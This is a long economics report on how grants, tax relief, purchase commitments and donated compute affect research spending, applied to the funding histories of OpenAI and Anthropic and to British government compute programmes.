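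But the two groups of studies also measured different things. Fowlie, Perloff and Zaklan measured plants' emissions, not how their owners spent the money. A power company that charged customers for permits it had received for free made extra profit, which its managers could have spent on acquisitions, as the lawsuit winners did. So the permit studies support the benchmark for day-to-day production but provide little evidence about a company's larger investments.

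A frontier AI developer makes both kinds of decision. When it decides how many queries to answer with its chips, it resembles the power plant, because a grant changes neither the price of a query nor the cost of answering it. When it decides how large to make its next training run, its managers have at least as much freedom as the managers of the firms that won lawsuits. But managers of a developer with as much cash as Anthropic can already overspend if they want to. A gift of $1 billion would add less than 1 percent to that cash, whereas the median lawsuit award was worth more than a fifth of the firm's assets. The permit studies are therefore the better guide to how such a developer would respond to a gift of ordinary size.

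A much larger gift could have effects closer to those of the lawsuit awards, though an AI developer's managers would probably spend it differently. DASA's managers bought oil wells when their own industry offered them little, while managers at an AI developer usually expect their best opportunities to be in AI. A young lab with a good project and little money is more like Jamesbury, and even a modest grant might lead it to invest more than the amount of the grant.

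## Studies of research grants, tax credits and purchase commitments

Many governments give research grants to small, young companies, which are more like AI start-ups than farms or power plants are. Governments also offer production-linked support for research, such as tax relief, contracts and promises to buy. Studies of these programmes therefore allow a rough comparison of grants with linked support.

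### Comparing firms on either side of a line

Agencies try to choose the best applicants, so winners would probably do better than losers even without the money. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, a method called *regression discontinuity*. For example, if officials rank 11 firms and can fund only two, researchers compare the second firm with the third, because the officials may have seen little difference between them. Chance differences between the two firms average out over hundreds of competitions.

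The method also works for tax relief when the law is more generous to companies below a certain size. In 2008 Britain extended its most generous research tax relief to companies with assets of up to €86 million, twice the earlier limit. A company with €85 million in assets and one with €87 million are otherwise similar. The comparison would fail if companies could understate their assets to qualify, or if officials could move the limit to favour a particular company.

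Even a good cut-off study measures the effect only on firms near the threshold. Like the studies of individual farms, it can also count a transfer as a gain, for example when a venture fund backs the winner instead of an equally good applicant that lost.

### Lump sums for energy start-ups

In this literature, the closest thing to an unconditional grant is the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) award, which Howell (2017) studied in *Financing Innovation*. Winners of the first stage, Phase 1, received up to $150,000 as a lump sum. According to an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), they didn't have to add their own money or give the government shares, and the department didn't monitor how they used the grant.

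Each competition had about 11 applicants and fewer than two winners on average, and the officials who ranked the firms didn't know how many would win. An award raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent and its chance of earning revenue from 52 percent to 63 percent. Howell found no sign that the winners' gains harmed the losing applicants.

A later report for the department, Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), adds that winners had about 19 percent more employees than they would have had otherwise. They also had 2.5 times as many patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. This is an increase of 150 percent (the report's summary mistakenly gives about 250 percent). With a different statistical model, the estimated increase is only about 30 percent. The estimates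 differ so much partly because most applicants had no patents and a few had many.

Phase 1 grants also gave winners an incentive to show progress, because only those that did could apply for Phase 2, which paid up to $1 million. In 2012 the department made 257 Phase 1 awards and 111 Phase 2 awards. If those numbers are typical, a Phase 1 winner had a 43 percent chance of a Phase 2 award. That chance was worth up to about $430,000 on average, nearly three times the Phase 1 award. Some of the apparent effect of Phase 1 may therefore come from the hope of winning Phase 2, or from the Phase 2 money itself.

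Phase 2 seems to have achieved far less per dollar. When Howell estimated the effects of the two awards together, each was associated with about 1.4 times as many citation-weighted patents, although Phase 2 cost nearly seven times as much. Phase 2 had no clear effect on employment or revenue. But this evidence is weaker, because each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants for a cut-off comparison. The applicants may also have been the less promising firms, since 55 percent of the Phase 1 winners that raised venture capital within two years never applied for Phase 2. Other applicants may have turned from inventing to selling, which patent counts don't measure.

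Howell infers that Phase 1 works by paying for a prototype that convinces investors. If firms had benefited just from having more money, the larger award should have helped more per dollar, because outside investors usually charge more per dollar for large sums. In May 2011, Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy company, won a Phase 1 award for modelling and prototype tests. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from venture investors. An AI start-up might use a small compute grant in the same way, to train a demonstration model.

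### Larger grants in Europe

In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern in the European Union's SME Instrument, a programme for small and medium-sized enterprises. Its large grants, which averaged €1.6 million, had substantial effects, while its €50,000 grants for early feasibility work had none.

The recipients had less freedom than Howell's. A large grant normally covered 70 percent of the eligible costs of an approved project, and the firm had to find the rest. The typical applicant was a firm about five years old with eight employees. Winning a grant raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 percent. It also raised the chance of receiving private equity by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with an average of 4 percent, and lowered the chance of failure by 4 to 7 percentage points.

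A minimum project size could explain both the American and the European results. Perhaps $150,000 is enough to build a working prototype, which may persuade private investors to provide the next million, while €50,000 pays only for a plan. If that is right, a funder can't infer from either study that small grants are better or worse than large ones, because the result depends on whether the grant covers what the recipient needs to get its next funding.

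In both the European programme and the one Howell studied, the money seems to have mattered more than any signal to investors that experts think well of the firm. The European programme gave a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to firms that deserved a grant but missed out for lack of budget, and firms with the seal did no better than firms without it. Howell found that the officials' rankings didn't predict success, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a mark of quality.

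The European grants also changed what firms worked on. In *R&D grants and the novelty of innovation*, Iori, Mina and Santoleri (2023) found that winners moved into technical fields new to them. The money may have made them more willing to take risks, or they may just have been carrying out the particular projects they had proposed to win the grants.

### Public money in place of private money

Neither Howell nor Santoleri and colleagues could see how much firms spent on research. A winner might have cut its own research budget by the amount of the grant and used the savings elsewhere. If a firm spends m more dollars of its own on research for each public dollar, total research rises by

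1 + m

dollars. When m is 0, the grant adds its full value. When m is −1, public money only replaces private money.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated m at about −1 for the SBIR programme, which Howell later studied at one department. Firms that did more research won more awards, but the awards replaced their own research spending dollar for dollar and didn't raise employment. Wallsten's firms were publicly traded, so most of them could probably raise money more easily than Howell's start-ups. Wallsten also had to use a statistical model to separate cause from effect, instead of comparing near-identical applicants.

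The way agencies choose projects could also produce this result. A Cato Institute article points out that an agency that picks the most commercially promising proposals will tend to support projects that firms would have financed anyway. The programme then has successful projects to report but adds little research. A donor who gives only to the most promising AI labs would face the same problem.

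Israel required most subsidised firms to match each public dollar with one of their own. In a 2000 draft of his study of Israeli manufacturers, Lach estimated m, the change in a firm's own research spending per dollar of subsidy, at 0.41. With matching, m would have been 1 if every subsidised project had been new, and −1 if firms would have paid for every project themselves, because each public dollar would then have saved them a dollar. The estimate would fit a mix of about 70 percent new projects and 30 percent that would have gone ahead anyway. The share of new projects could be higher, because Lach found that firms also slowed or closed other projects after receiving a subsidy.

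The published version, Lach's *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2002), separates firms by size. Small firms spent 11 more shekels of their own for each shekel of subsidy, while large firms seemed to spend less, though that effect was not statistically significant. Most of the money went to large firms, so the average effect was 0.23 shekels, which was also not significant. An m of 11 is hard to believe when the matching rule required only 1. Small firms that were about to grow may have been the most likely to apply.

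Bronzini and Iachini's *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014) found a similar but more believable difference between small and larger firms, using a cut-off comparison in northern Italy, where firms also had to share the cost of their projects. Across all firms, the subsidies had no significant effect on investment. Small firms raised their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, so m was about 0. Larger firms invested no more than they would have without it.

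### Tax relief

Tax relief leaves a company free to choose its projects, but the company receives more only if it does more research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies on either side of Britain's new size limit for more generous relief. The extra relief raised both research spending and patents, and the effects lasted up to seven years. The researchers saw no sign that companies had adjusted their assets beforehand to get under the limit.

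In a 2016 draft of the study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated the elasticity of research with respect to its cost at about 2.6. At that elasticity, a company doing $100 million of research would expand it to about $131.5 million if tax relief cut the cost by 10 percent. The government would pay $13.2 million of the total, so each public dollar would add about $2.40 of research, including $1.40 of the company's own money.

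Companies can also relabel ordinary work as research to claim more relief. *Innovation output* (American Economic Association, 2023) describes this as a long-standing concern. Relabelling would raise reported spending but wouldn't produce inventions. Patents also rose, even after adjusting for quality, so relabelling can't explain the whole effect.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the large response to companies that were short of finance. A refund arrives too late to help such a company in the same year, but over seven years each refund can pay for some of the next year's research. The finding means that 2.6 is probably too high for a company that can already finance everything it wants.

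### Defence contracts and open competitions

Governments also pay for research they want to use themselves. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examined whether such spending increases or displaces private research in rich countries. An industry with good prospects may attract both public and private money, so the study used changes in military research budgets, which often rise for political reasons such as a war. In the 2019 version of the study, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

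ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, converted an estimate of 4.3 percent for defence research into dollars. It calculated that each public dollar spent on American defence research in 2004 brought in roughly one private dollar. But part of that private dollar may come from competitors and suppliers that received no public money. Firms may also invest because they hope to sell weapons or equipment to the military later, whereas an unconditional grant doesn't come with a prospective customer.

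The US Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition at the same time. In conventional competitions it specified the technology it wanted, and in open ones firms proposed their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers within each kind. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the firms' technology. Conventional awards produced no new technology but made firms more likely to win further conventional awards.

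Different firms entered the two kinds of competition, which could explain part of the contrast. But a 2021 version of the study found that even conventional awards increased innovation when the topic was less specific, so giving firms more freedom seems to help in itself. This is the best evidence that a funder can get more innovation by loosening its conditions. It doesn't show what would happen without any conditions, because winners of the open competitions still had to propose something the Air Force liked and could hope for military orders.

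### Promises to buy vaccines

A purchase commitment pays only for a product that works. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers received for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Manufacturers that promised to supply the vaccine for ten years received $7 a dose for an initial quantity and at most $3.50 a dose after that.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) compared the rollout of pneumococcal vaccine, which had a purchase commitment, with that of rotavirus vaccine, which had none. In the countries the programme served, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. A comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other reasons for the difference. The first pneumococcal vaccine manufacturers had nearly finished developing their products before the commitment's terms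 took effect, so the case is better evidence about building factories than about research.

The American purchases of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 illustrate why a promise to buy may not be enough for a firm that is short of cash. Pfizer took no American money for development, though its partner BioNTech received German public funding. Pfizer agreed to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only after the vaccine was authorised and delivered. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received about $955 million toward development as well as a purchase contract. A young AI lab with a good plan but no cash would be closer to Moderna's position than to Pfizer's.

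### Research per public dollar

The table shows how much total research rose per public dollar in the studies that allow an estimate. The British figure is based on the assumption that tax relief cuts the cost of research by 10 percent.

| Support | Source | What the recipient had to do | Additional research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| American small-business awards | Wallsten | Win with a research proposal | About $0 |
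| Italian grants, larger firms | Bronzini and Iachini | Share the project's cost | About $0 |
| Italian grants, small firms | Bronzini and Iachini | Share the project's cost | About $1 |
| Israeli grants, all firms | Lach | Usually match each public dollar | $1.23 to $1.41 |
| Defence research | ITIF | Usually carry out military research | About $2 |
| British tax relief | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Spend more on research to receive more | About $2.40 |

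The Italian figures measure investment in general, not only research. Howell's energy awards and the European grants are missing from the table because nobody measured the recipients' research spending. Santoleri and colleagues instead compare these two programmes by patents, and estimate 0.76 patents per million euros for the European grants and 0.88 to 0.96 for the American awards. The European figure is very rough because it assumes an average of four patents per firm, which is hard to reconcile with a sample in which only about 8 percent of firms applied for any. Vaccine commitments don't fit the table either, because the money buys doses as well as research.

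Linked support had the larger effects, as the theory predicts for firms that can already finance what they want. This only weakly confirms the theory, because none of the grants in the table was unconditional and a matching rule can itself force a firm to spend more. The defence figure may also include research by firms that received nothing, and the British figure comes from companies that responded unusually strongly. A fair test would give similar companies either a grant or tax relief of the same value, but none of these studies did that.

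The table also leaves out most of the benefit to other firms. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) studied states that automatically topped up federal energy awards, which is close to giving firms unconditional funding. They estimated that for each patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. In a 2026 review of the small-business programme, Cohen also writes that the energy awards can stimulate complementary innovation at other firms.

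### Who responds most

Smaller and younger firms respond more in nearly all of these studies. In Howell's data, Phase 1 winners no more than two years old produced about 12 times as many patents over the next three years as similar applicants that lost. The effect on older firms was not statistically significant. Each award a firm had already received from the department also reduced the effect of a new one on its citation-weighted patents by about a fifth.

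Percentages exaggerate this pattern. One more patent doubles the patent count of a firm that would have had one, but raises the count of a firm that would have had 20 by only 5 percent. The Italian and Israeli studies are more useful because they measured amounts of money, and they too found that small firms added more per unit of subsidy.

Size and age are also imperfect signs of a shortage of finance, but more direct measures show a similar pattern. The European grants had larger effects in countries where credit was scarce and in industries where firms usually find it hard to borrow. Howell found larger effects when venture investors were making fewer deals. A start-up that wins a grant during an AI investment boom may therefore gain less from it than it would in a slump.

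The best comparisons for a large, well-funded developer are Wallsten's listed companies and the larger Italian and Israeli firms, where grants added little or nothing to research spending. Even these firms were tiny compared with a leading AI developer, but their results suggest that a research grant to such a developer would mostly replace money it would have spent anyway. For a start-up that can't raise money, it is reasonable to expect a grant to increase research spending by at least the amount of the grant, and sometimes to attract private money as well.

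### What the studies leave out

Patents are a poor measure of AI capability because a lab may publish a new method or keep it secret instead of patenting it. Research spending is a better measure, but it can rise without adding much research when a shortage of chips or skilled people pushes up prices and salaries. A study of AI grants would need to record how much compute successful and unsuccessful applicants used and how their models performed on the same tests.

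These studies hardly measure harm, and none records accidents or misuse. A patent counts as a success whether the invention makes a technology safer or more dangerous, and the Air Force study treats military adoption as a benefit. The studies therefore can't show whether a grant that speeds up research also leads a lab to test its products less carefully.

The 2025 papers on defence and the Air Force don't isolate AI developers either. The closest evidence is from Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), who studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Some agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a company far more data than other agencies could. Companies whose contracts came with more data later wrote substantially more commercial software.

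The contracts were production-linked, since the companies had to provide a service to the police. But comparing data-rich with data-poor contracts shows how an extra resource can affect a company that can't easily buy it elsewhere. Scarce compute might have a similar effect. An important difference is that a company can use the same data for its government work and its commercial products at once, but can use a chip-hour only once.

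## Records of gifts, investments and compute given to AI developers

OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations, and the people who led Anthropic's first funding rounds said they worried about the dangers of AI. The records of both labs show where the money went and what funders and founders said they wanted from it, but not what either lab would have done without it. Both labs are also among the most successful AI developers in the world, and a lab that achieved nothing with its gifts would have left far fewer records.

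Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought in 2024. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents for its account, notes that the court filings are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI has published other emails that support its side.

### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless, so he told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover any shortfall. According to OpenAI (2024), the charity received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In a later history, OpenAI (2024) puts the cash at $137 million and adds compute credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. By these figures, over 40 percent of the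 gifts came as compute.

The best-documented gift is a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation, recommended in March 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. The foundation expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work the money paid for. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

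The payments were fixed for three years, but the foundation listed questions that would guide its later decisions. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it to do so. The foundation would also ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups likely to make progress toward transformative AI. OpenAI therefore had some reason to stay at the frontier if it hoped for a second grant. The foundation and OpenAI also had personal ties. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

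The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million was roughly a third of its yearly spending.

Donations stopped being enough for OpenAI when its researchers decided they needed much more compute. In emails released by OpenAI (2024), its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of chips mattered less. By June 2017 researchers could combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and he thought the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wanted to expand from 600 chips to 5,000. That would cost at most about $18 million in the first year, which donors could still have paid, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year. He believed that less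 than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for compute and staff, and that it had created a company under the charity's control to raise the money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. At the time, OpenAI estimated that it had to raise about $10 billion, more than 70 times all the cash it had received in donations.

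This looks like a severe financing constraint. OpenAI had no shareholders to pay and far more projects than money, so donations probably increased its research. They may also have attracted investors by paying for early results, as the small energy awards that Howell studied did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company invested because he and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. But investors might have paid for that early work too. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk suggested setting up an ordinary company with a charity beside it.

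### What the lawsuit adds

Musk could stop funding OpenAI at any time, so only the money he had already given was unconditional. In late 2017, while he was asking for majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company, he withheld his funding, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. If Hoffman had refused, OpenAI might have had to accept Musk's terms.

At the 2026 trial, Musk said of his $38 million in gifts to OpenAI that he "gave them free funding to create a startup", according to Gold and Delouya's *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations carried no commitment to remain a non-profit. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon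 Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty to its original mission. The verdict therefore leaves open how far a charity must respect what donors thought they were paying for, so a donor who wants conditions is safer putting them in writing.

### Compute from Microsoft

Cloud companies discounted compute for OpenAI because they expected something in return. In 2016 Amazon was supplying it with $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then offered $60 million of computing for the same price if OpenAI would "evangelize" its Azure cloud service, according to emails reported by GeekWire. Elon Musk wrote that the proposal made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. OpenAI still made Azure its main cloud service. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella later testified that the company had expected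 the low price to bring promotional benefits, according to Quartz.

Microsoft's offer was nominally an 83 percent discount, but because it covered a fixed quantity, it amounted to a $50 million gift for a lab that wanted more than $60 million of computing. OpenAI soon wanted much more, and in 2017 it asked for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. Sherwood News reports that it sought discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Windows Central reports that OpenAI also offered to share its technology in return for more sponsorship. Microsoft's cloud managers decided the publicity wasn't worth the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

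By 2019 Microsoft was more eager to invest. Scott had compared its systems with Google's and become "very, very worried". Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and gained an effective veto over major corporate decisions. Fortune (2019) expected some of the money to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. The Information later reported that the deal included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models practically for free. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 also took the form of computing, according to Fortune (2023).

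Credits were probably almost as good as cash for a lab that planned to buy billions of dollars of compute. They also led to a new supercomputer, which Microsoft and OpenAI built within six months of their first deal and which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020 (GeekWire). This is the clearest case in either lab's record of a jump in capability following a large supply of compute. Microsoft's support came with conditions, and the case doesn't show that this support was necessary, because Google or Amazon might have supplied the compute instead.

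The conditions became more commercial over time. OpenAI built its first product in 2020 because it needed to show investors that its technology could earn money. In 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million of revenue before making its next investment, of up to $10 billion. This effectively made the investment a milestone payment, and OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. The condition changed what the company worked on in a way that the foundation's $30 million apparently hadn't.

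### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned about AI, led its first funding round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away his fortune, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. Both men received shares, so these were investments and not grants, but Anthropic's investors accepted that it had no product to sell at the time.

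This patience seems to have affected one important decision. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. An investor who needed quick revenue might have objected to the delay. The only evidence is Anthropic's own account, which shows a delay in release but not in development, since the money had already paid for training a powerful model.

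Tallinn has come to doubt his strategy. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but that "Plan A failed". He complained that people in the industry who worried in private avoided acting on the danger in public. When an interviewer asked whether he had told Anthropic's leaders to stop, he said he didn't try because it wouldn't work.

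### Influence and acceleration

Defenders of this kind of funding say it frees a lab from commercial pressure and gives funders influence over safety. OpenAI's founders took the first view in 2015, when they said the charity would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Influence over safety was Open Philanthropy's main reason for its grant and Tallinn's reason for investing.

The blogger Ben Hoffman was the strongest early critic of the grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that if OpenAI's work was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI's existence made a race with Google's DeepMind more likely. He thought the work was more likely to be irrelevant, and said that in that case OpenAI drew money and attention away from groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make superintelligent systems safe.

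The record partly supports the claim about commercial pressure, but a lab without that pressure isn't necessarily slow. In 2019 OpenAI said it could do the most good by working only on new AI technologies, not products. A lab with no customers can use all its chips for research. Revenue targets may have made OpenAI less careful about releases, but they also forced it to spend money on salespeople and to use chips to answer queries.

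The claim about influence has a deeper problem, because a funder usually gains influence by being hard to replace, which is also when the money adds most to capability. Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million and a worried investor offers $20 million of it. If other investors would have provided the $20 million, his money doesn't speed up the lab, but the lab can ignore his advice, and the investor he displaced may put the $20 million into a competitor. If nobody else would have provided it, the lab has to listen to him, but it can now spend $100 million instead of $80 million.

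A board seat can avoid this problem because it outlasts the money. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, but the charity's board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023. By the next day, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ him and his staff, and it estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion. The board's legal control gave it little power once the staff could leave and an investor was ready to pay them. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

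In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) valued the charity's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion after a reorganisation, nearly a thousand times the cash it had received in donations. Taylor also says that the charity still controls the company. But most of the charity's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it could lose a great deal of money by slowing the company down.

Hoffman's worry about a race has held up better than his guess that the work would prove irrelevant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI and the resources it uses, credits ChatGPT with starting the AI boom. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, more than quadrupled its AI sales in 2023. OpenAI also employed several of the people who later founded Anthropic, so its donors helped to train the founders of another lab. But by the time ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft had provided far more money than the donors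 had, and Google had been building similar models. The donors probably brought the race forward, but nobody can tell by how much.

### The pledge of 20 percent

In the best-known test of an earmark, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new safety team over four years.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised compute would have quickly become a smaller share of its total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Gigawatts here measure the electricity that the equipment can draw. If "secured" meant the 0.2 gigawatts, a fifth of it would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or 7 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 2 percent a year later. If OpenAI meant to spread this amount over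 the four years instead of providing it in each of them, the 2 percent falls to about half a percent. The shares would be larger if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

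These people were anonymous and may have been disappointed with the company, and OpenAI may have counted safety work by other teams toward the total. It never published figures that would settle this. The pledge also concerned the company's own chips, so no donor could demand a report on their use or withhold the next payment. The episode is therefore good evidence that a public promise does little by itself, but weak evidence about a grant with a contract and an auditor. A funder who writes such a contract should state the earmarked amount in chip-hours per year, or as a share of current compute, and say which projects count. Even then, the lab could cut its own safety spending in response.

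### Money, chips and power in 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon contributed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, so about two-thirds of the money came from companies that sell computing or chips. OpenAI will probably spend some of it on compute from these investors, as in Microsoft's deals.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If spending tripled again in 2027, the $122 billion would last about a year and a half without revenue. OpenAI has also committed $1.15 trillion to long-term infrastructure. The Decoder reports that the company hopes for $145 billion of revenue in 2029 and expects its cash outflow to reach around $115 billion by then. So OpenAI can pay for this year's plans but depends on investors for later ones.

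Anthropic looks more financially secure. It had $131 billion on hand, which would pay for more than seven years of compute at its spending rate in the first half of 2026. But that is less than 60 percent of the minimum it owes Google and Amazon over the next decade, so it too is relying on rapid revenue growth.

Both companies say that compute limits their growth. OpenAI notes that its capacity and revenue have each tripled every year, but a company with more revenue can also buy more chips, so this doesn't prove that more chips would have brought in more customers. Altman gave better evidence in early 2023, when he told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

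The shortage is partial. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a developer can sometimes rent chips from another company, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX. It is harder to tell whether chips or electricity are the tighter limit. A developer needs both, as well as a building for the equipment, and OpenAI had to find room for 1.3 gigawatts of additional equipment in 2025 alone. Giving a lab time on a working machine therefore helps it more reliably than giving it chips.

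### Where another unit of compute goes

The best published breakdown of an AI developer's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to the news reports Epoch AI used.

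If OpenAI had divided a gift of $68 million of compute in the same way, about $45 million would have gone to experiments and other research, $5 million to final training runs and $18 million to users. But a company may use extra chips differently from the ones it already has. In 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, so OpenAI would probably have put any extra chips into its largest experiment. In January 2023, when many people were waiting for ChatGPT, it might have used them to serve customers.

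Either way, the $68 million gift would have been small, equal to 1 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about 0.14 percent of the budget for 2026. Under Gan's square-root rule, a 1 percent increase in all of the company's research compute would have made progress about half a percent faster.

The table shows how long some of the sums in these histories would pay for OpenAI's compute at its planned rate for 2026.

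| Support | Amount | Time it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $30 million | 5 hours |
| Anthropic's first funding round | $124 million | 22 hours |
| All cash donations to OpenAI | $137 million | 1 day |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1 billion | 1 week |
| Microsoft's 2023 investment | $10 billion | 10 weeks |

In 2017, donations of $10 million a year could cover a third of OpenAI's budget. A donor of ordinary means can no longer fund that share of a leading developer's budget, but the same money could still matter to a small lab, especially one that copies methods the leaders have already tested. Epoch AI points out that when most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. On the 2024 figures, that fraction might be about a tenth.

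## Government compute programmes and who gains from them

Governments rarely give AI developers unconditional cash, but several now offer free or cheap compute. Most of these programmes are for small companies, which are more likely than OpenAI or Anthropic to be short of money. A grant can therefore change what a recipient does, but it adds to the world's compute only if suppliers can provide more.

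### Free hours on British supercomputers

Britain's Sovereign AI, a £500 million government venture fund, comes close to offering an unconditional compute grant. The UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes awards of up to one million GPU hours (hours of use of one AI chip) per start-up on the country's public supercomputers. The first six recipients, announced in April 2026, included a company that builds coding software for defence and one that studies brain diseases. The fund judged applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for compute, and it doesn't increase a recipient's award if its sales rise.

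One million hours equals about 114 chips running for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours to train its V3 model in 2024, not counting earlier experiments. The largest British award is therefore enough to train a serious model, but not one that competes with the leading models in 2026.

The fund also agreed a right of first refusal with some recipients, which lets it take up a future investment before outsiders can. This gives the start-up no reason to use more or less compute, but it could make private money harder to raise, because an outside investor may not want to spend months studying a company if the government can then take the deal. Government backing might also reassure investors, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

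In its first three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 chips and could supply at most 48 million GPU hours a year. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to start-ups. The number of applications doesn't show that the companies would otherwise have gone without compute, since a company that planned to rent chips would also apply for free ones.

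Smaller companies can apply through a quicker route. UKRI, the British research funding agency, offers each approved project 20,000 hours to use within three months (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). A company that has used over 90 percent of its hours can ask for 10,000 more if it still has time to use them. This resembles base updating for farmers, but it gives companies little reason to waste compute, because a company that needs only 15,000 hours gains nothing by using over 3,000 more to qualify for hours it doesn't need. The rule mainly rewards companies that work quickly. On a larger route, UKRI holds back the full award until applicants show that their planned use is feasible and works at scale, so part of that award depends on reaching a milestone.

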